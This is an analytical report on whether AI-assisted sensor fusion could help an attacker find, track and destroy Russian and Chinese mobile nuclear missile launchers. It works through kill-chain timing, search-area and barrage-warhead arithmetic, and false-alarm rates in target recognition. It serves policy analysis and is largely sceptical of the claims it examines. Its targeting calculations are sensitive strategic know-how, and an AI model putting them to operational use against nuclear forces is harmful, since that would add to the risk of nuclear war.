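# Sensor fusion and the kill chain against mobile nuclear forces

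## What a disarming strike has to do

A disarming strike is a first strike meant to leave a nuclear-armed state unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is the most ambitious form of counterforce, which means attacking an adversary's weapons, in this case nuclear ones, rather than its cities. The obstacle is the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that survive a first strike and can still be used in reply. A government that expects even a modest number of warheads in retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. Sam Winter-Levy, a policy researcher, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that this fear of reprisal is a key check on what technologically powerful states can do to weaker nuclear-armed ones. He argued that if AI removed this check, a state could become unrivalled in its ability to coerce its adversaries.

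Governments protect a second-strike force by hardening it or by hiding it. A silo, a reinforced shaft that holds a missile, is hard to destroy, but it never moves, so anyone with satellite pictures can find its coordinates. Submarines are very hard to find but expensive to build and keep at sea. A missile on a heavy truck is cheaper to hide but much easier to destroy, so its safety depends on nobody knowing where it is. The truck, called a transporter-erector-launcher (TEL), carries the missile, raises it upright and fires it.

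*Russian nuclear forces, 2026*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counts about 198 of these launchers for Russia's intercontinental missiles, 180 for the Yars and 18 for the older Topol-M. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, estimates that China has about 24 launchers for the intercontinental DF-31A, 28 for the larger DF-41 and seven brigades with the newer DF-31AG. China also has some 300 launchers for the DF-26, a shorter-range missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The United States, Britain and France have no mobile land-based nuclear missiles.

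Any disarming strike on Russia or China therefore has to include truck-mounted missile launchers. The attacker must find them, tell them from other vehicles, track them as they move and destroy them before they fire. It is unclear whether AI can join those steps into a chain that is fast and reliable enough. Chinese military researchers appear to take the possibility seriously, based on a New York Times review of more than 100 of their studies, reported in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

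### How a mobile launcher lives

A mobile launcher spends most of its life parked in a garage at a garrison. Garrisons are easy to find. Kristensen and colleagues publish the coordinates of China's missile brigades and estimate the number of DF-41 launchers by counting garages. Nearly all Chinese warheads are stored elsewhere, most in regional depots or in a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. In a crisis, special units would bring them to the brigades by road or rail.

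Analysts describe six stages of Chinese alert. The first is everyday readiness. In the second, bases speed up their preparations and tighten security, and the third is maximum readiness. The fourth gives certain base commanders the authority to launch once they receive a formal order. The fifth is a preparatory order, with exact timings, that sends the mobile units to their launch sites, and the sixth is the launch order. A launch site can be just a concrete pad beside a road. In March 2022, about 24 DF-26 launchers took part in an exercise on a string of new pads along a single valley. A launcher can wait in a tunnel on its way from the garage to the pad.

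Russian launchers follow a similar pattern. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, found that some garrisons have outgrown their buildings, so support vehicles stand outside under camouflage nets. At least five of the mobile divisions have the Peresvet laser, which the Russian defence ministry says is meant to cover the launchers' manoeuvres. It may do this by blinding spy satellites. According to the defence news site Army Recognition, a Yars regiment that has left its garrison relies on frequent moves, decoys, concealment and a quick shift to rough launch areas.

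Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist, pointed out in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) that a mobile launcher also needs a guard force with its own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew for safety. All these people have to communicate, so the convoy is larger than a single truck and produces more communications to detect.

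### Six steps against one launcher

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to confirming its destruction. US forces count six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase goes back to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, who forecast that it would be possible within the first quarter of the 21st century to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" came later.

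The US military's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), lists the inputs and outputs of each step. Suppose a launcher left its garrison overnight and is now on a mountain road with four escort vehicles.

**Find.** Analysts start with priorities and a collection plan, which lists the valleys, bridges and known pads worth looking at. A satellite passes over one of them and records a long vehicle on a road that was empty the day before. This step produces only a candidate, which may be a launcher or a timber lorry.

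**Fix.** Operators turn more sensors on the candidate vehicle. Before passing it to the next stage, they need a positive identification, a position accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the vehicle will stay vulnerable. If it will reach a tunnel in twelve minutes, all the later steps have to be completed within that time.

**Track.** The operators now have to follow this particular truck through all the remaining steps, until the effect of the attack is clear. If the convoy drives under trees and two similar convoys come out, the operators have to repeat the fix, and possibly the find.

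**Target.** Commanders decide whether to attack and with what. They check the launcher against legal and political restrictions, choose a weapon within range, estimate the collateral damage, clear other forces out of the way and approve the strike. According to the manual, this can take a long time because there are so many requirements to meet. The president must approve any use of an American nuclear weapon.

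**Engage.** The attacker sends the order to a unit, which must receive and understand it before firing. The launcher can keep driving until the weapon arrives, so the attacker needs either a weapon that can receive an updated position in flight or a blast wide enough to cover the distance the launcher may have gone.

**Assess.** A sensor observes the spot again, and analysts make a first judgement of whether the weapon hit and what it did. Under *JP 3-60*, this first judgement is generally not enough to recommend another attack, although a confirmed miss can justify one.

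### Sensors and sensor fusion

Optical cameras on satellites and aircraft produce the images that people find easiest to read, and the best can show what kind of truck is on the road. These cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal infrared cameras work at night and can pick out a warm engine, but clouds block them too.

Synthetic-aperture radar sends out its own pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its flight path into an image. It works in darkness and through cloud. The images take skill to interpret, and echoes from nearby buildings or rocks can hide a launcher.

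Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the frequency shift their motion causes in the radar echo. One aircraft or satellite can cover a wide area and show the traffic on a whole road network as dots. The dots give little information about vehicle type, and each one disappears when its vehicle stops.

Signals intelligence is the interception of radio, radar and telephone emissions. A single transmission can reveal a unit's position and identity. A convoy that keeps radio silence or plugs into a buried cable leaves far less to intercept.

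Drones can carry any of these instruments and circle for hours, whereas a satellite in low orbit is overhead for only minutes. But drones over Russia or China would first have to survive the air defences.

Human agents and cyber intrusions supply information that instruments miss. Bracken's 2016 examples were hacked security cameras and mobile phone cameras. A camera at a garrison gate can time a departure to the second but cannot track the vehicle once it is out of view.

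Sensor fusion means combining data from several of these sources into one estimate of what is where. It involves two operations. Association is deciding which reports concern the same object, and estimation is merging those reports. The gain from merging is easy to compute. Say one sensor locates the launcher with a typical error of 400 metres and another, whose errors are unrelated, with a typical error of 300 metres. Weighting each report by its precision gives a combined error of

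1 / √(1/400² + 1/300²) = 240 metres,

which is better than either sensor alone. If the two reports came from different trucks, though, the same arithmetic yields a precise position somewhere between them, where there is no truck at all. Fusion is only as good as the association that precedes it.

### What AI could do at each step

AI mostly helps between the sensor and the decision, with work that analysts now do slowly or don't have time to do.

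| Step | What AI could do | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search every image of a region and rank the likeliest hiding places | Whether a sensor looked there at the right moment; what lies under rock |
| Fix | Classify the vehicle and merge reports from several sensors | Detail that the sensor never recorded |
| Track | Associate successive sightings with one truck and predict its route | The length of the gap between looks |
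| Target | Assign weapons to launchers and redo the plan as they move | The number of weapons within range; who holds the authority to approve |
| Engage | Compute a new aim point during flight | The speed of the weapon and the distance it must cover |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Smoke, cloud and the wait for the next pass |

Claims about how much this would add against real launchers tend to be general. *AI at the Nexus of Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits AI with finding potential launch sites in map data and anticipating an adversary's moves, but its argument is based on what such software could do in principle, not on trials.

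A large improvement in one step also doesn't produce an equally large improvement in the whole chain. The attack succeeds only if every step does. If p₁ is the chance that the find step works, p₂ is the chance that the fix step works given a successful find, and so on, then the chance that the whole chain works is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. With 95% at each step, an invented and rather generous figure, the product is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If AI made the find step perfect and the other steps stayed the same, the product would rise to about 77%. For the chain to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

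A kill chain that succeeds 74% of the time against each launcher would leave about 52 of Russia's 198 mobile launchers, most of them armed with missiles that can carry several warheads. If each step in the chain succeeded 99% of the time, about twelve launchers would remain.

This calculation is crude in both directions. It counts the assess step, although a strike can destroy a launcher without anyone confirming it. It also allows only one attempt. A second complete attempt with the same odds, and no shared cause of failure, would raise 74% to 93%, provided the launcher had not fired by then. Against a launcher parked in its garage, the first three steps are almost unnecessary because the attacker already knows the location.

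### Everything else at the same time

Trucks are one part of the problem. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, set out the rest in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. By his account an attacker must meet six requirements together:

- prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires its missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands;
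- locate the missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes;
- locate and destroy the mobile launchers;
- destroy every silo, which takes almost a direct hit;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use such weapons at all.

*Current status*, a running count of Russia's strategic forces, listed 208 missiles on 13 submarines, 112 in silos and 198 on trucks in January 2026. Kristensen and colleagues note in their survey of Russian forces that the silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes. An attacker who began with the trucks and worked through them carefully would alert the crews of the silo and submarine missiles while they could still launch.

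Interception differs from the other items on Pimpale's list because it can make up for failures in them. The better an attacker's missile defence, the more launchers its strike can miss and still succeed. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has kept all six items out of reach, and that AI could cut the cost of designing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. This role for AI differs from those in the table. Software cannot shorten the gap between two satellite passes, but cheaper engineering could do so by making more satellites affordable. Pimpale expects his proposed radar constellation for finding submarines to locate mobile launchers as well.

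Pimpale's forecast rests largely on the share of aerospace spending that goes on desk work, and he is more confident about cost than about the hunt for launchers. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he judges a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible because the launchers would still be in garrison. If they had dispersed, he expects satellites and AI image analysis to locate "most of them", but he concedes that defenders could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. Missile defence would have to stop missiles fired by the remaining launchers, and for this he imagines around 100,000 interceptors in space. The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with a 55% chance of a hit by his figures.

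### Where analysts disagree

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), Bracken argues that mobile targets could not be tracked reliably until recently, but that AI, together with phone hacks, computer vision, space sensors and drones, now makes it possible to follow and destroy them. He gives the example of a car insurer whose phone app learns a customer's habits well enough to tell a parent's driving from a teenager's. The example shows how much a pattern of movement can reveal, but the insurer's customers install the app in return for a discount, while a missile crew has every reason to leave its phones behind.

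Others expect hiding to keep its advantage. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that an attacker would need near certainty, which remains very hard to reach even with AI (*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*, 2026). Kristensen and colleagues judge, without calculating it, that launchers in tunnels across China's mountains make it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent retaliation by at least some missiles.

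Bracken claims that an attacker can now track and destroy mobile targets, while his opponents claim that it cannot destroy all of them, so the two camps are partly answering different questions. An older analysis by Li Bin of Tsinghua University, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), does not fit neatly into either camp. Li doubted that a planned American radar constellation could follow the DF-31 persistently if China took simple countermeasures. He still concluded that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for an imprecise location by striking a wider area, so how well its sensors must perform depends partly on how many warheads it is willing to use against each launcher.

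## Time from detection to impact

The area an attacker has to strike depends on how old its information is when the weapon lands. A satellite may fix a launcher's position to within a few hundred metres, but if the truck is moving, that position gets worse with every minute of analysis, approval and flight. The time budget is the time available between detecting a launcher and its moving out of reach or firing. Seven delays have to fit inside it:

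T = sensing + downlink + processing + identification + decision + retargeting + flight

Sensing is the wait between a first clue and the moment a satellite or aircraft can look at the right spot. Downlink sends the raw data to a ground station, and processing turns that data into an image. Identification is deciding that the object is a launcher. The decision is the approval to strike, retargeting gives a weapon the new coordinates, and flight is the weapon's travel time to the target.

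| Delay | Minutes in this example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 7 | Modelled average for a notional set of radar satellites |
| Downlink | 2 | Assumed |
| Processing | 5 | Assumed |
| Identification | 10 | Assumed |
| Decision | 15 | Low end of a Chinese estimate |
| Retargeting | 5 | Assumed |
| Flight | 25 | Calculated for a ballistic missile over 6,000 km |
| Total | 69 | |

None of the times given here is a measurement. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) cites a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study that modelled the use of 21 radar satellites to find mobile launchers. In the model, getting an image took seven minutes on average, and detecting a fairly fast-moving target took 2.5 to 6.5 minutes under the most optimistic assumptions. Real satellites are slower. Planet's 21 SkySat camera satellites, for example, pass over a given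 target about six times a day. Times have been measured for conventional strikes in past wars, but those attackers did not have to send a missile from another continent.

The attacker has to hit the launcher before it leaves the place where the sensor saw it. Once the crew has an order to fire, the attacker also has to hit the launcher before the crew can carry out that order.

If a crew parks for D minutes at each hiding place and a satellite images the truck at a random moment during a stay, the chance that the truck is still there t minutes later is 1 − t/D, for t up to D. In the example, 62 minutes pass between image and impact, excluding the wait for the satellite, which comes before the image. The truck would still be there in 83% of cases with six-hour stops, 48% with two-hour stops and none with one-hour stops. But moving more often puts the truck on the road more often, where it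 is visible to moving-target radar and to anyone with a phone.

### How far a launcher can get

A truck driving at 40 km/h covers 10 km in 15 minutes. If it can go in any direction, the attacker knows only that it is somewhere inside a circle with a radius of 10 km, which has an area of about 314 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the radius is 20 km and the area about 1,260 square kilometres. For a speed v and a delay t,

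area = π × (v × t)²

so doubling the delay makes the area four times as large.

An attacker with no newer information can try a barrage, firing enough nuclear warheads to destroy the launcher wherever it has gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes several to a dozen warheads per launcher if the launcher has to stay on a single road, and at least several dozen if it can choose among several roads or drive off them.

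A rough calculation gives similar numbers. It assumes that one warhead disables any launcher within 3 km, though the actual distance depends on the warhead's yield and how sturdy the launcher is. After 30 minutes on a single road, the launcher could be anywhere on a 40 km stretch, 20 km in each direction. Each warhead covers 6 km of road, so the attacker needs seven. In open country, each warhead covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 45, and more in practice because the circles overlap.

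Attacking Russia's 198 mobile launchers would take 1,386 warheads at seven per launcher, or 8,910 at 45 per launcher. The United States has around 1,800 deployed warheads, according to Stanciuc, and would need many of them for silos. Attacking China's 28 DF-41 launchers would take 196 warheads if each launcher were confined to one road, which helps explain why Li Bin worried about the size of the American arsenal even though he doubted American sensors.

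Launchers rarely have a full circle to hide in. A heavy truck cannot climb a steep slope or cross a river without a strong bridge, and in a mountain valley it may have only two directions to go. Junctions enlarge the search because each side road adds another stretch that the attacker has to cover. The truck is slower off the road, and the search area shrinks with the square of its speed. At 10 km/h, half an hour gives it a radius of 5 km and an area of about 79 square kilometres.

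A late start by the launcher's crew also helps the attacker. If the crew needs ten minutes to pack up, it can drive for only 20 of the 30 minutes between detection and impact, and the area where the launcher could be shrinks from 1,260 to about 560 square kilometres. If the launcher stays parked, its position remains uncertain only by the sensor's original error, so a slow missile works as well as a fast one if the crew receives no warning. But early-warning satellites can detect a ballistic missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, and a defender that passes the warning on quickly gives its crews most of the flight time to move.

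### Flight times

Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, depending on distance and trajectory. A submarine can shorten the flight by moving closer to its target. Cruise missiles from aircraft or submarines would need hours to reach strategic targets inside Russia or China. In two hours a launcher truck can be 80 km away, so a cruise missile is of little use against a moving one unless the missile can receive new coordinates or search for the truck on its own.

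Hypersonic weapons travel long distances through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. One kind, the boost-glide vehicle, rides a rocket into space, re-enters the atmosphere early and glides the rest of the way. In 2019 General John Hyten told a US Senate committee that a ballistic missile took roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that time or less, depending on its design and launch point.

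Fetter and Sankaran call the speed advantage of glide vehicles over ballistic missiles modest at best. They cite modelling by Cameron Tracy and David Wright in which a glide vehicle takes 19 minutes to cover 6,000 km and a ballistic warhead on the usual energy-saving path takes 25. Over 8,500 km the times are 28 and 31 minutes. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, a flatter and lower path that has been available to countries for decades, would arrive two to four minutes before the glide vehicle.

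Shortening the flight by six minutes matters more against a truck than against a silo, because the area the truck could have reached grows with the square of the time. A launcher that starts driving when the missile takes off can reach any point within about 870 square kilometres during an ordinary 25-minute ballistic flight, but only about 500 during the glide vehicle's 19-minute flight. The glide vehicle would therefore cut the search area by roughly 40%, and a depressed trajectory would cut it further.

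If an aircraft or drone is already overhead, 10 km from the truck, and its missile flies at the speed of sound, the missile takes about half a minute to arrive and the truck moves some 330 metres. The crew can also watch the truck until the missile hits. This is the best answer to the flight-time problem, but it works only if the attacker can get aircraft past the air defences and keep them there. Fetter and Sankaran point out that in peacetime these aircraft cannot fly over an adversary's territory at all.

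### Changing the target in flight

An attacker could also send the missile a newer position after launch, which is called in-flight retargeting. Each update shrinks the circle the launcher could be in back to zero. A truck at 40 km/h takes four and a half minutes to drive 3 km, so one nuclear warhead that covers that radius is enough if the last position it can act on is less than four and a half minutes old. A conventional warhead that has to land within, say, 30 metres would need a position less than three seconds old, so in practice it needs its own sensor to find the truck in the last part of the flight.

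To hit a moving truck, the attacker needs a sensor that keeps it in view during the weapon's flight. A ground station or satellite has to turn each sighting into coordinates within a minute or two. A radio link then has to carry the coordinates to the weapon, which must be able to change course toward them.

Existing American ballistic missiles fall short on the last two. About ten minutes after launch, the final section of the missile releases its warheads, which cannot manoeuvre afterwards. Even if the missile could receive an update at that moment, the launcher would still have the last 15 minutes of a 25-minute flight to drive, and could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres by the time the warheads arrived.

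Engineers long ago solved the problem of steering a warhead towards a target that has moved. The United States developed manoeuvring warheads in the 1970s and put one on the Pershing II, a medium-range missile, in the mid-1980s. Such a warhead can change course by hundreds of kilometres, though only in the last minute of flight. That is far enough to reach a truck, which can drive about 17 km in 25 minutes.

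An adversary might jam the link that sends information to a missile after launch, transmit false coordinates or divert the warhead. According to Fetter and Sankaran, concern about such countermeasures has kept the United States from equipping its nuclear ballistic and cruise missiles to receive information in flight. They conclude that using satellite tracking against mobile nuclear targets would require either a large force for barrages or a large number of new long-range missiles.

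### Which delays AI can cut

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe how AI could update the list of targets as intelligence arrives and prepare the technical details of a strike. They expect officers to review and approve the changes before they take effect. Existing software can already compose the authenticated launch message once a leader has made a decision.

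In the worked example, processing, identification and retargeting together take 20 minutes. The table shows the effect of using AI to cut this to two minutes, and then the added effect of further changes. Each area covers everywhere the truck could be if it started driving at 40 km/h, in any direction, when the satellite took its image.

| Change, added to those above it | Minutes from image to impact | Possible area (km²) |
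|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 5,370 |
| AI cuts the 20 minutes to 2 | 44 | 2,700 |
| Approval takes 90 seconds instead of 15 minutes | 30.5 | 1,300 |
| A glide vehicle replaces the ballistic missile | 24.5 | 840 |
| Every step before launch takes no time | 19 | 500 |

In this example, AI alone halves the area by saving 18 minutes. But even in the last row, the attacker would need at least 18 warheads for one truck in open country, or five if it is on a single road. Better software before launch cannot reduce the total time below the flight time.

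Continuous tracking would bring most of the same benefit. An attacker that keeps the truck in view while analysts work and commanders deliberate can load its latest position just before launch, so the earlier delays don't enlarge the search area. For that attacker, faster analysis matters mainly when the launcher is about to fire or reach a tunnel.

The wait for a satellite stays the same unless, as Pimpale expects, AI makes larger constellations affordable. Governments choose how long authorisation takes. They could shorten it now, without AI, by letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, or keep it long even if the software improves.

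### Fast software with fast weapons

In a 2023 thesis, Major Ryan Kerns of the US Air Force argues that the United States could solve the problem of mobile targets by combining hypersonic glide vehicles and cruise missiles with advanced surveillance and machine-learning software, according to the summary in Air University's *Mobile Nuclear Posture, CONUS Deployment Constraints, and Movement Security*. He argues that this combination would significantly shorten the kill chain, so the United States could threaten launchers it previously could not target and would not need mobile missiles of its own.

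The worked example partly supports this, since fast software and a glide vehicle together save 24 minutes even if approval still takes 15 minutes. Launching from closer could save more time. The United States is developing hypersonic weapons mainly to deliver conventional warheads over short and medium ranges. A weapon that averages 1.5 kilometres per second, about five times the speed of sound at high altitude, covers 1,000 km in 11 minutes. However, its launch platform would have to get that close, and many places where Russian and Chinese launchers could hide are deep inland.

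The last few kilometres are harder, because a truck can still drive more than 7 km in eleven minutes. That is far outside the blast radius of any conventional warhead, so Kerns's argument depends on the weapon receiving updates or finding the truck by itself. Glide vehicles have an advantage because they can turn earlier and more widely than manoeuvring ballistic warheads, but a truck doesn't get far enough during the flight to require very large turns. The Congressional Budget Office also found that hypersonic weapons could cost a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvring warheads. An attacker willing to trust a radio link could put one on either weapon.

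### The 90-second claim

In one of the Chinese studies covered by the New York Times review of November 2026, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. In the fuller version of their sentence in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026), the gain would come from integrating "AI and other technologies" into nuclear decision systems.

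The claimed 90 seconds therefore covers only one of the seven delays between finding a Chinese launcher and destroying it. It excludes the wait for a satellite and the missile's flight. The saving would still be considerable, at 13.5 to 28.5 minutes. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that the United States might become able to strike as soon as it saw the missiles move, according to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026). Even then, the launcher would have the whole flight time to get away.

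It is less clear whose decision the researchers had in mind. Fifteen to 30 minutes is close to the flight time of a ballistic missile, so the range may describe how long a president has to respond to an incoming attack. Al Bayan treats the 90 seconds as the time available for a decision in a nuclear crisis rather than the time American staff work takes. The attacker in a disarming strike, by contrast, chooses when to launch it. A president could therefore approve the whole operation beforehand and let commanders adjust the aim points. The approval would then take up little or none of the available time, with or without AI.

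There is little public evidence for the number. The sentence is about what the United States could do, and the press reports that quote it cite no trial or timing to support it. Noude notes that the review reports fears and forecasts, does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, and contains no official statement from Beijing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in an earlier study that Chinese experts overestimated American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections.

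There is also a risk that Americans who cite a Chinese warning as independent confirmation are citing a forecast that came from American writing. Lora Saalman, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observes that Chinese academic work on AI and nuclear forces draws on Western, particularly American, writing. The Chinese papers discussed in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) include overviews of Western reports on how AI could improve detection, tracking and strikes.

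American officials do want faster decisions. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials said that AI could speed up decision cycles, but that a machine alone would never decide to use a nuclear weapon. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of American nuclear policy, keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to such a decision. Saalman cautions that this may be changing, since the Trump administration did not publish a review in 2025. A human could take part in a 90-second process if software prepared everything in advance, but would have little time to question the software's output. Philip Reiner, who co-wrote the primer on nuclear command, told the New York Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything that informs a leader's decision on whether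 to fire.

Chinese concern about tracking predates the 90-second figure. Saalman describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report which argued that AI reconnaissance had made China and Russia more worried about American efforts to track mobile launchers. The report said AI could upset the nuclear balance by making retaliation less credible, even if the ability to retaliate survived. It also listed ways for a defender to respond, including attacks on the sensors, deception, and inputs designed to fool the other side's algorithms.

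## Why most alarms are false when targets are rare

The worked example for the time budget allowed ten minutes for identification and assumed the result would be correct. Automatic target recognition software does this job by detecting objects in sensor data and sorting them into types. When it searches a whole country for a few launchers, even very good software raises mostly false alarms, because there are so many other trucks to mistake for launchers.

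### One hundred launchers among a million trucks

Suppose an attacker has images of 1,000,000 truck-sized objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. The base rate, the share of objects that are launchers, is 0.01%. The attacker's detector catches 95% of launchers. Its false-positive rate, the share of other objects that it wrongly flags as launchers, is 1%.

The detector flags 95 of the 100 launchers. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 objects, which is 9,999. Operators therefore receive 10,094 alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%.

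Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. If L means "this object is a launcher" and A means "the detector raised an alarm", then

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) / [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

= 0.95 × 0.0001 / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0094.

The 95% in "catches 95%" is the share of launchers that the system detects. It doesn't measure precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

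Before any alarm, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 9,999. A launcher is 95 times as likely as an ordinary truck to set off the detector (0.95 divided by 0.01), so an alarm multiplies the odds by 95, to about 1 to 105.

A better detector that still caught 95 launchers but had a false-positive rate of 0.01% would raise only about 100 false alarms, so 49% of all alarms would be real.

The attacker could also run a second detector with the same performance as the original and keep only the objects that both flag. If their errors are fully independent, about 90 launchers and 100 other objects remain, so 47% of the alarms are real. Independence means that a truck wrongly flagged by one detector is no more likely than any other truck to be wrongly flagged by the other. This assumption still has to be tested. If both detectors make exactly the same mistakes, the share of alarms that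 are real stays at 0.94%.

Requiring two independent detectors to agree also raises the number of missed launchers from five of the 100 to about ten. Requiring a third to agree would raise precision to 99% but leave 14 launchers unflagged.

Accuracy, the share of all objects that a program labels correctly, is a poor measure when targets are rare. If one object in 10,000 were a launcher, a program that called every object an ordinary truck would be 99.99% accurate and would find no launchers. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) reports an accuracy of 95% or higher, but that figure alone doesn't show how many alarms would be real in a search of a whole country.

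### Setting the threshold

A detector normally gives each object a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold detects more launchers but also flags more ordinary trucks.

The table shows the trade-off for the detector in the example. It assumes that scores for ordinary trucks form a bell curve and that those for launchers form the same curve, shifted towards higher scores.

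| Launchers caught, out of 100 | False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.01% | 100 | 37% |
| 95 | 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 99 | 5% | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 99.9 | 19% | 189,000 | 0.05% |

If operators raise the detection threshold until only 100 false alarms remain, they miss 40 launchers. They need a better detector to catch 95 launchers with the same number of false alarms.

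The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let M be the harm from leaving a real launcher alone, F the harm from striking a harmless truck, and p the probability that an alarm is real. Striking is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If the odds that an alarm is real are 1 to 105, M must be more than 105 times F.

An attacker that has already begun a nuclear war would probably accept that ratio, since a surviving launcher can destroy a city and a false alarm only wastes a weapon. But it would run out of weapons, because the United States has only about 1,800 deployed warheads for 10,094 alarms. Even striking the 190 alarms left by two independent detectors would take 1,330 warheads, at seven for each target confined to a road, and more than half would fall on ordinary trucks.

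In a crisis, before anyone has fired, a false alarm can do much worse than waste a weapon. If software wrongly shows launchers moving to their launch sites, a government may strike first because it believes it is about to be attacked.

### How recognition systems perform

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of synthetic-aperture radar research, divides recognition into detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which names them. Many published tests cover only classification and start from a small image that already contains a vehicle. These tests show how well a program handles changing conditions, but they don't provide the false-positive rate needed for the million-truck example.

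For more than 25 years, the usual test for programs that identify vehicles in radar images was MSTAR, a set of American images from the 1990s showing ten types of military vehicle. Programs now score about 99% on it, but the test is easy because the vehicles stand on grass and the radar points down at nearly the same angle in the training images (17 degrees) and the test images (15 degrees). *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists a single serial number for each type, so the T-72 tank in the test images is the same tank that appears in 299 training images.

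In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at China's National University of Defense Technology built a harder test. They flew a drone carrying radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and compared how well ten programs identified the vehicle type. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Difference between training and test images | Best score |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
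| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Steeper view from above | 43.1% |
| City, factory and woodland instead of open ground | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides | 29.0% |

Changing the radar settings reduced performance modestly, while changing the terrain or viewing angle reduced it severely. In woodland, where a launcher might well be hidden, seven of the ten programs scored below 7%.

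*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives part of the reason. Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every MSTAR image and trained a network on the surrounding ground. The network still identified the correct vehicle 73% of the time, and 63% of the time on the Chinese images.

Shaya then trained a network on complete images from two simple scenes. It scored 96.8% on other images from those scenes and 22.8% on new scenes. Removing the background in both training and testing raised the score on new scenes to 30.8%, so the familiar background had been lowering that score.

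Gaps in the training images also produced confident mistakes. In another of Shaya's experiments, the training set showed 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9% of the test images of those ten types and labelled 89.5% as one of the 30. A launcher that an attacker had photographed only from other angles might therefore be labelled as a crane lorry. Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever its angle is too far from the nearest reference angle, which the operator can check without a better network.

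These scores don't directly measure how many launchers would be found. A missile launcher is much bigger than most vehicles, so it may be easier to pick out than one of 40 civilian models. But the Chinese drone flew no higher than 400 metres and recorded details of 12 to 15 centimetres. According to Liu and colleagues, the large satellite radar collections are mostly coarser than a metre, which makes vehicles hard to detect.

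Automatic detection has also been difficult in optical images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from a French military site and a Norwegian test range. The frames showed tanks, howitzers, armoured carriers and civilian vehicles. They came from a private collection that no public model could have trained on. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not identify their type.

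The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the results at every threshold into one number out of 100%. The best detector reached 29%. On aerial pictures, the best result was 19%, or 27% after extra training on civilian drone footage. On a stricter version of the score, no detector exceeded 10% for objects seen from the air that covered fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32). A truck 20 metres long and 3 metres wide would cover about 670 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimetre detail, so it would fall below that size.

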